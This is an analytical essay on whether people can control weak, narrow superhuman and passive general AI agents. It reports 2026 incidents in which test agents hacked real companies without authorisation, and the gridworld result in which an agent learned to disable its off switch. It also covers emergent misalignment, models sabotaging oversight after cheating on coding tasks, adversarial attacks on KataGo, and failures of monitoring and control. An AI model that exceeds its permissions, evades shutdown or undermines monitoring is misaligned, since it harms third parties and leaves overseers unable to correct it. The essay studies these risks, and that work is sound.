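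Nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner knew the internet connection was open, so no person stopped any of the attacks in progress. The software library's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. The research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, but this was probably luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on July 23, about three months after the earliest incident in the July account.

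These agents were strong at hacking, so they are imperfect examples of weak agents. An agent below expert level at everything might not have kept going for 34 hours or got round so many obstacles. But Anthropic reports that the agents in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. The research model succeeded against one of some 9,000 targets, apparently by trying many until it found one that was poorly secured. A considerably weaker agent could plausibly have done the same.

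The incidents are better evidence about the second premise than about the first. Anthropic found no sign that any of the agents tried to hide what it was doing. Complete records of the attacks were on Anthropic's own computers, but for months nobody was looking, so the chance that anyone would notice them was close to zero.

That also makes the problem fairly easy to fix. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It has built live monitors that can block an agent's actions, and in its tests they reliably catch this kind of behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one further case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August from its own tests. The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorized actions.

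### What it takes to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present for people to lose control of AI systems. The systems would need sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy them in settings that gave the systems access and opportunity to do harm. The overpowering argument relies on the systems lacking sufficient capabilities.

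The report supports the argument on the evidence available in February. It found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control. When models tried to undermine oversight in laboratory tests, they typically failed in basic ways or were easy enough to catch. These results help a defender of the argument answer the repeated-attempts calculation, because they suggest that failed attempts are conspicuous.

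There are two reasons to be careful with the report. First, researchers can only count misbehavior that somebody detected, so their records tend to overstate how often it is detected. The January incident had already happened when the report came out, but nobody knew about it. Second, the report judged that agents could not yet work alone for long periods because they lost track of their progress and failed on longer tasks. Runs of 10 to 34 hours suggest that this judgment was already becoming outdated.

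By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, had taken a less reassuring view of the OpenAI incident. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably keep agents under control.

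The February report and the panel define loss of control slightly differently. In the report, it means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and none of the 2026 incidents came near that. For the panel, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A system's weakness is a much better defense against the first kind of failure than against the second.

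### Hardware, money and law

The best reply to all this is that people don't have to stop an AI agent every time, because they own the computers, control the bank accounts and have the police. An agent needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for both. A large AI model would also be harder to hide than Conficker, a small program that could sit unnoticed in an office computer for years. The model would take up so much of the machine that its owner would soon wonder what was wrong.

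Lack of money also slowed Mythos 5, but didn't stop it. According to Anthropic, it tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed, then eventually found a free alternative. A larger operation couldn't run on free services for long. The people who fought Conficker used the law to take over the worm's addresses, which kept it from doing the damage many experts had feared.

This reply is persuasive for an agent that runs in a few large data centers with limited permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that a customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than a system with access to cloud computing.

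It works less well for agents that need little hardware, and weak agents are the most likely to need little. Aguirre wants specialized chips in large clusters to run only with regular permission from a remote authority, which could switch a model off by withholding that permission. The requirement would start at clusters that can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that were common when he wrote, so it wouldn't cover an agent that runs on a handful of chips. Aguirre also expects that AI of any given ability will eventually spread, because it is software and it is useful. If a developer has published a weak agent for anyone to download, thousands of people may be running copies, and some of them won't want to turn theirs off.

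The other half of the reply is that weak agents give themselves away by making conspicuous mistakes, as the Morris worm did. But people notice these mistakes only if they check for them, as the Mythos 5 incident shows. The software library, which had automatic checks, removed the package within about an hour. Anthropic had a record of the whole attack but learned of it only when it went back to look.

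People can probably overpower a weak agent if they are monitoring it and can reach all its copies, and if it is weak at the skills that would matter in a conflict with them. A safe harbor based only on the agent's performance at its intended tasks does not cover any of these conditions. Requiring the developer to test those other skills too, monitor the agent and keep a way to stop every copy would be a modest change, but nobody could meet the last requirement for a model that anyone can download.

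## Narrow superhuman agents: the argument that one domain confines them

Nobody can beat a chess engine at chess, so the safety of a superhuman agent can't rest on people being able to overpower it, as a weak agent's can. The usual argument is instead that the agent's one domain confines it. A chess engine chooses moves to gain an advantage on the board, and it has no representation of its operators, its hardware or its off switch, so it cannot resist being shut down however well it plays.

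The way a chess engine picks a move makes this plausible. It tries each legal move on an internal copy of the board, does the same for the opponent's replies, and continues for many moves ahead. Then it scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. The search covers only chess positions, so it can never reach a state in which the computer is switched off, even with a million times the computing power.

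The argument has three premises:

1. The agent has a fixed set of actions, and their effects stay inside the domain.
2. The agent's model of the world covers only the domain.
3. The agent's goal lies inside the domain.

If the premise about actions holds, the engine could not interfere with its off switch even if it had a reason to. The premises about its model and goal imply that it has no such reason.

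### Instrumental goals on and off the board

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the same example to argue the opposite. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) warned that a chess robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Survival and resources are instrumental goals, meaning they help with almost any other goal an agent has. A robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so one that wants to play chess should try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) added that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, although some very smart adults still argued against it.

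*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, gives perhaps the clearest reply. A chess program's goal is defined relative to a search space, the set of possible chess games, and has no meaning outside it. On this view, more computing power could never lead the program to act outside the game.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that a system would be dangerous if its actions could reach far enough. Omohundro assumes a system that acts in the world and can model the effects of its actions. The Responsible Intelligent Systems post concedes that a program whose actions reached beyond chess could well find the tactics he describes, and gives the example of a military drone that someone has taught to play chess. The main question is therefore how far a given system's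 actions can reach.

Chess engines have instrumental goals, but these goals only involve things on the board. The engines capture pieces, protect the king and try to turn pawns into queens because doing so helps with almost any plan for winning.

A simple formula shows when staying switched on becomes an instrumental goal too. Suppose that an agent achieves nothing once someone switches it off. The value of an action *a* is then

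(1 − p(a)) × V(a)

where p(a) is the chance that someone switches the agent off after it does *a*, and V(a) is what it can expect to achieve otherwise. If p is the same for every action, it has no effect on which action is best. This is roughly the chess engine's situation, since operators don't reach for the switch more often after a knight move than after a bishop move. (Longer games do leave more time for interruptions, so an engine that learned from interrupted games as if they were losses might learn to win faster.) But if one of the available actions lowers p, a good optimizer will tend to choose it unless it costs too much in V.

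### An off switch inside the agent's world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a world with such an action. An agent crosses a small grid that represents a warehouse, gaining 50 points for reaching the goal and losing one for every step. The route leads through a corridor with an interruption square, which has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. The freeze represents people turning a robot off so that it doesn't collide with other workers. The agent can also make a detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

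*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, gives the length of each route. The direct one takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted agent ends up with about −100, so the direct route is worth on average

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

The detour is worth 38 every time. In fact, pressing the button would pay off even if the chance of interruption were only 3%.

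Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they also kept a safety score hidden from the agent. It counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the direct route scores 42 and the route via the button scores 38. They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not.

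The difference comes from how the algorithms learn. A2C estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now, interruptions included, so it gives the corridor a low score. Rainbow estimates what each action would be worth if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. When the agent froze, the program recorded its action as "up", which didn't move it, instead of "left", the move it had chosen, so freezing never lowered Rainbow's estimate for going left. Rainbow's result depended on this detail, which required a small change to the code.

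A2C is about as narrow as an agent can be. It had four actions and no model of people, and it did not plan ahead. It still learned to disable its off switch by trial and error, so an agent can learn to avoid an off switch without understanding what it is. If an agent's actions can affect the switch, a limited model of the world gives little protection.

The experiment doesn't refute the confinement argument, because A2C never left its grid and the researchers had put the switch there on purpose. But it does mean someone has to check whether the switch is inside the domain. Rainbow's result is somewhat reassuring, since it shows that the right learning method can remove the incentive even when the switch is within reach. That would be an extra safeguard, though, and showing that a system is narrow doesn't show that the safeguard is in place.

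In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of these worlds to four language models without explaining the goals or the rewards. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a safety score of about 41, close to the maximum, while two GPT models scored well below zero. But Qwen had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. It moved straight into it, froze, and concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

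A chess engine is also safe because it lacks information. Chess positions could never give it information about its off switch, whereas a sentence of explanation might have been enough for Qwen.

### What counts as one domain?

The confinement argument usually comes with a board game as its example, but "one domain" could describe many kinds of work.

| Domain | What the system does | What its actions can affect |
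| --- | --- | --- |
| Board games | Makes legal moves | Pieces on a board |
| Protein structure | Predicts the positions of atoms | A file that scientists read |
| Driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The car, its passengers and other people on the road |
| Financial markets | Places and cancels orders | Prices, companies and other people's savings |
| Persuasion | Sends messages | What people believe and do, possibly including its operators |
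| Computer security | Runs commands and programs | Any computer it can connect to, possibly including its own |
| AI research | Designs and trains models | New AI systems, possibly general ones |

The argument works well for the first two. AlphaFold is hardly even an agent, since it outputs a predicted structure and stops.

Driving is harder to classify. Keep the Future Human calls it nominally narrow, but adds that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough. A car can't gain access to its own computer by driving, so in that sense its actions confine it. But suppose a company rewards its cars for completed trips, and its operators often stop cars in one district. A system that kept learning could learn to avoid that district, much as A2C learned to avoid interruptions. The company would probably notice, and could fix the problem by choosing the routes itself.

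A trading program may only be able to place and cancel orders in a financial market. But if the firm halts the program when its recorded losses pass a limit, the program's own orders affect whether it is halted. It could learn to keep a bad investment because selling would record the loss. Any profit it makes would also be useful far outside the market, although the program would need some other action to spend it.

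If a system's domain is persuasion, its skills can also work on the people who operate it. A system that is superhuman at selling insurance has much of the skill it would need to talk its operators out of switching it off. The company could keep it from contacting them, but it would still talk to thousands of customers and could persuade them to complain to the company or write to a newspaper. *Keep the Future Human* treats AI for personalized persuasion as a significant threat even among permitted systems and expects companies to use more of it.

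In computer security, the off switch and the records people use for monitoring are often software. Engineers can put a hacking system in a sandbox, but it is good at escaping from such environments. In the 2026 break-ins, a configuration mistake was enough to let Anthropic's agents reach real companies. Those agents were general models, but a narrow hacking program would have had the same open connection.

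Even if the argument holds for a system that only does AI research, the models it builds could still be dangerous. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler pointed out that AI development consists of tasks that AI can automate, and that AI services could include "developing new services, both narrow and broad". A system that only designs and trains models might never interfere with its off switch, but one of those models could be a general agent that does.

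Aguirre's distinction between narrow and general systems doesn't separate these cases. He counts AlphaGo as narrow but MuZero as general, because MuZero can learn many games. But a copy of MuZero that has learned only Go is as confined as AlphaGo. A system that writes only sales messages has the fixed and limited range of tasks that his definition of "narrow" requires, but its one task is to change people's minds.

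### Narrow products made from general models

Even in a harmless domain, the argument depends on the agent knowing nothing about other domains. This is true of AlphaFold, which learned from data about proteins, but a developer can also make a narrow product by fine-tuning a general model. This means taking a model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task, which can be much easier than training a new model from nothing.

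Aguirre expects such systems to be common under his scheme. He points out that companies had already started moving towards them because large models are expensive to run. Companies "distill" a large model into a smaller, more specialized one by training the small model to imitate the large one.

A language model fine-tuned to play chess was probably trained on text about computers, companies, off switches and Omohundro's chess robot, so its model of the world covers far more than chess. Its goal may also extend beyond chess, because fine-tuning only adjusted a system that already did many other things. If it can only send moves to a chess website, its limited actions may still confine it. If it plays through a computer's command line, it could also try to edit the file that stores the position.

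Asking such a product about a subject outside its domain is a quick test of whether it is narrow. If a coding assistant can give marriage advice, its range of tasks isn't fixed and limited, even if its developer intended it to be.

### What narrow training does to a general model

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behavior on many others. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks with insecure answers, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

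The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

Insecure code is one of several triggers. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when the researchers trained it by rewarding incorrect answers instead of showing it examples.

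The effect varies a great deal in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in behavior from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

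Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result about very large models. Their two newest models were the least affected. This is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual network to change it much, and the other model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.425 for deception despite scoring only 0.079 overall.

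Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. If they are right, a narrow product can inherit a villainous persona from its general-purpose base model, and narrow training can activate it.

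Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

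This partly supports the argument for confinement, because the damage fades with distance. But the distance depends on more than subject matter. When Li and colleagues rewrote their advice datasets as code and their code datasets as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. An inspector who knew only that a product was "for medicine" could not predict which other subjects its training would affect.

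Developers can do a lot to prevent or reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues saw no misalignment after fine-tuning on correct advice, and about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

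Confirming that a repair has worked is harder. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparent, almost immediate recovery came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common remedies reduced the misalignment, but some of it still appeared in response to triggers, including harmless-looking prompts. A safety test without those prompts would miss it.

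Nearly all of these experiments measure what models write in answer to questions, so they are not evidence that a specialized model will resist shutdown. A result from Wang and colleagues comes closer to such evidence. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. A developer could cause this accidentally by using a test that is easy to cheat on.

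The rates may matter less to the confinement argument than the fact that the models answered at all. A system confined to code could not have answered questions about ruling the world. All of the models, including those whose answers were always polite, were general models with a specialty.

### Limits that an inspector can check

A defender can reply that engineers can keep a system narrow by limiting its training data, inputs and actions, and that an inspector can check these limits.

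Limiting the training data is most convincing as a way to confine a system when the developer trains it from scratch. An inspector can look through a set of protein structures and confirm that it contains nothing about people or off switches. Such training can also take little computation. *Keep the Future Human* estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. The approach suits driving less well, because the car needs some of the knowledge an inspector might want to leave out.

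Adjusting a general model's data is a weaker substitute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different early training data. Some behaved considerably better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

Limiting a system's inputs can keep it from learning more once it is in use. For example, a protein program that accepts only amino acid sequences cannot receive an email about its replacement. Input limits are of little use for a fine-tuned language model, because it already knew that AI systems can be replaced before anyone limited its inputs.

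Limits on actions are the most useful, because they can work whatever the system knows. Engineers can place a small conventional program, called a wrapper, between the model and the world to pass on only permitted commands. A language model that can output only legal chess moves can do little with its knowledge of off switches. *Keep the Future Human* proposes mathematical proofs that such programs have certain properties, such as that a person can shut the system down. In early 2025 such proofs were possible for quite short programs, and a wrapper can be far shorter and simpler than the model inside it.

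But a wrapper controls only what leaves the system. A chess move affects only the board, while a sales message affects its reader, and new code may run somewhere else. A wrapper could easily check a message's length and recipient. Checking whether the message was manipulative would require a good model of people, and a wrapper with such a model would need its own safety argument.

A safe harbor for narrow systems could therefore require developers to show both that the product has one purpose and where the effects of its permitted actions end. The developer of a Go program could do this quickly, and a carmaker could probably do it with a lot of work. Developers of systems for persuasion, trading, hacking or AI research usually couldn't do it without adding restrictions that make the system less autonomous, such as having a person approve each action.

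## Narrow superhuman agents: the argument that they are predictable

An agent confined to one domain can still cause harm if there are people in that domain. A driverless car that never leaves the road can hit someone on it. For systems like this, the control argument also depends on people knowing what the agent will do.

Predicting a narrow superhuman agent could mean forecasting its next action, the final result of its actions, or the situations in which it will fail. Someone can be good at one of these and very bad at the others.

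### Forecasting the win but not the moves

According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, whoever writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who wrote in 1993 that authors trying to imagine a future with superhuman minds felt "an opaque wall across the future".

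The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 blog post, that people can know something useful about a stronger mind even when they can't predict its actions. He imagined a chess player who picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to the moves of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky would be equally unsure of either player's next move, but he would expect Kasparov to win and the random player to lose. More generally, according to *Vingean uncertainty*, people become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the outcome as the program gets stronger.

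The best-known example is from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. It won the game, and the match by four games to one.

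Even the win was predictable only to people who knew how strong AlphaGo was. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 himself.

AlphaGo's loss to Lee in the fourth game illustrates the remaining kind of forecast. Lee played an unexpected move in the center, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Nobody had known that it would play badly in this kind of position. According to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, the mistake came at move 79, but AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning didn't drop until about move 87.

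### Which forecast does control need?

Aguirre calls AI systems "inherently unpredictable" because people cannot reliably determine what actions they will take to reach their objectives. This kind of unpredictability concerns a system's next action, and it applies to AlphaGo as much as to full AGI. But control doesn't seem to require predicting the next action, just as a taxi passenger doesn't need to know in advance when the driver will change lanes.

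Forecasting the final result is more useful, but it covers only what the agent is trying to achieve. Someone can be sure that a chess program will win without knowing how many pieces it will have left, or that a driverless taxi will reach the airport without knowing how close it will come to a cyclist on the way.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that even a novice can predict that a chess program won't reach out and upset the board. Control needs this prediction most, but it comes from knowing what the program can't do, so it depends on the confinement argument. It is also of little help in a domain where ordinary, permitted actions can hurt people.

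In such a domain, people need to know where the agent will fail so they can keep it out of those situations or have somebody ready to take over. An agent's skill doesn't provide this knowledge and may even hide the need for it, because people have few failures to study when a system rarely fails.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that is stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang's team trained a second program solely to beat it. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker learned by playing against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

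When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to estimate how KataGo would reply. This gave it a fairly good forecast of KataGo's next move, something a person can't have without a machine's help. The forecast helped the attacker find KataGo's weaknesses. A developer could use the same method to look for failures, but so could anyone else with a copy of the program.

The team's first successful attack relied on a quirk of the scoring rules, and many Go players dismissed it as a technicality. In the next attack, which was much harder to dismiss, the attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can easily beat the attacking program.

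More computation didn't remove the weakness. KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit. KataGo could still lose to the attacker when it used ten million visits per move.

People could also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer's help. He convincingly beat several superhuman programs, winning 14 of 15 games against one of them.

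KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes what happened next:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after training on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The training helped somewhat, since the attacks won less often and became harder to find. But both new attacks still used a ring of stones, with different shapes inside it, and a human player could easily deal with any of these shapes. Newly trained attackers also got past two other defenses, which were repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network.

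Millions of ordinary games had not revealed the flaw. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let P(x) be how often situation x comes up, and f(x) the chance that the system fails in it. The overall failure rate is

Σ P(x) × f(x)

summed over all situations. Testing estimates this sum for the situations that come up in the tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous ring arises in one ordinary game in ten million. A tester who watched a million games would then have about a 90% chance of never seeing one. An attacker changes P(x) by steering almost every game towards a ring. KataGo is the same program in both cases, with the same f(x), but its failure rate goes from almost nothing to 97%.

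The attack on KataGo shows that people can know almost exactly how strong a system is without knowing where it fails. The test was harsh, because the attacker had a copy of KataGo and could train against it indefinitely. Many narrow systems will never face such an opponent. Losing at Go also harms nobody, so the result doesn't show that people have lost control of KataGo.

### 271 million miles without a driver

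Driverless cars have the largest real-world record of any narrow autonomous system that can hurt people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For serious injuries, the reduction was 95%.

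Waymo's average crash rate is well estimated, because with about 180 crashes, chance alone would move it by only around 15% in either direction. The human rate is less certain, because Waymo adjusts it for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found a similar reduction using a different measure. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police.

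These comparisons use typical drivers, including tired and drunk ones, so they don't show that the cars are better than the best human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars had problems.

In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones. The next month, after this had happened at least 13 times, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars for a software fix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

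On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on another freeway tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

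The department called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as largely isolated. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an error can be very rare per mile and still recur across a large fleet. An entry that injures nobody also doesn't count towards the injury rate, even if workers had to jump out of the way.

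Waymo's engineers surely knew that construction zones were difficult, but they evidently didn't foresee which closures the software would misread. By November they had known about this weakness for months and had tried to fix it. The failed fix resembles KataGo's retraining, because in both cases the developers knew what kind of failure to expect but not every form it would take.

The episode supports the control argument in another respect. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market on the day of the California order, including in states where the order didn't apply, and its cars kept running on city streets. People couldn't predict each failure, but they could withdraw the whole fleet from the part of its domain where it was failing. They had time because the failures were spread over months and hadn't yet hurt anyone.

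### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In financial markets, people may have much less time, as they did when software failed at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, describes the failure in detail. The software was ordinary code written by people, with no AI.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained a feature called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

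In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old switch for Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders turned on Power Peg on that server, and without its counter the program did not stop when those orders were filled.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

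The damage from a failure like this is roughly

rate of damage × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop)

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. At that rate, the account that collected them would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, so most of the delay came from diagnosis. The account held positions from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell where the growing ones were coming from. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

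Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but these messages weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC also describes an earlier incident in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system. Knight made changes to prevent a repeat of that exact problem but didn't look more broadly at what else could go wrong.

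The Knight failure is weak evidence about superhuman agents in particular, because it came from an ordinary mistake, a single missed server, that a second technician could have caught. But a learned trading agent could act as quickly, and the staff running it would have no readable code to search for the cause of a failure. At that speed, a person with an off switch is too slow unless something automatic has already limited the damage.

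### Where testing and proof work

Defenders of the argument can reply that a fixed domain lets engineers find failures in advance. Engineers can test every case, use statistics to bound the failure rate, or prove mathematically that certain failures are impossible. Each method works in some domains.

Testing every case requires a very small domain. Computers have calculated perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, so engineers can check a program's moves in those endings one by one. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, which is too many to check this way.

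Statistical testing can cover much larger domains. If a system fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the system will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the tests, and that nobody changes it between testing and use. Only relevant trials count. To show that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 construction closures, Waymo would need its cars to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any. Miles of clear road would not count, and Waymo might have to start again after a major software change.

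Formal proof doesn't depend on how often a situation comes up. In 2017 a team at Stanford University proved several safety properties of small neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. The team's method also found inputs for which another desired property failed. Each network took only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and nobody has managed to define a closed lane precisely in terms of them, so engineers can't state the property they would need to prove.

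| Domain | Can engineers test every case? | Do test statistics carry over to use? | What can they prove? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess endings with up to seven pieces | Yes | Not needed | That every move is the best possible |
| Simple collision advice for aircraft | No | Mostly, if the simulated encounters are realistic | Some properties of small networks |
| Protein structure | No | Yes, for proteins similar to the tested ones | Little, but laboratories can check a prediction |
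| Go | No | Yes against ordinary opponents, no against attackers | That moves are legal |
| Driving | No | Yes for common situations, less so for rare ones | Safe following distances, if the sensors are right |
| Financial markets | No | Poorly, because other traders adapt | Caps on orders and positions |
| Computer security | No | Poorly, because opponents look for gaps | Properties of small programs, such as a wrapper |

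The reply is therefore strongest for small domains with precise rules and no opponents. Even in the lower rows, engineers can often prove a limit on the damage without predicting the failure. A simple program that blocked orders above a fixed total would have stopped Knight's losses early, whatever had caused them.

US rules already required brokers to have such a limit in 2012. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the company's controls and concluded that they met the rules. The department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it didn't consider what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. A safety case for a narrow agent could easily have the same gap.

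## Passive general superhuman systems: the argument that people stay in charge

The argument for allowing a passive general superhuman system is that it only gives answers, and a person decides what to do with them. A cap on orders can protect a trading firm because engineers can list everything a trading program is able to do, but nobody can write such a list for a system that answers questions on any subject. People couldn't outwit the system either, since it knows more than the experts in almost every field.

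Suppose that a bank regulator asks such a system how likely savers are to rush to withdraw their money from a struggling bank, and how to prevent it. The regulator stays in charge if three premises hold:

1. The system has no aims about the world, such as a preference about what happens to the bank.
2. Nothing happens until a person acts on the answer.
3. That person understands enough to choose.

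The safe harbor for passive systems covers only the second premise.

### Oracles and tools

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered various ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They worried that a superintelligent system might have flawed goals, which an oracle could pursue through its answers.

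In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether such a system needs goals at all. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another.

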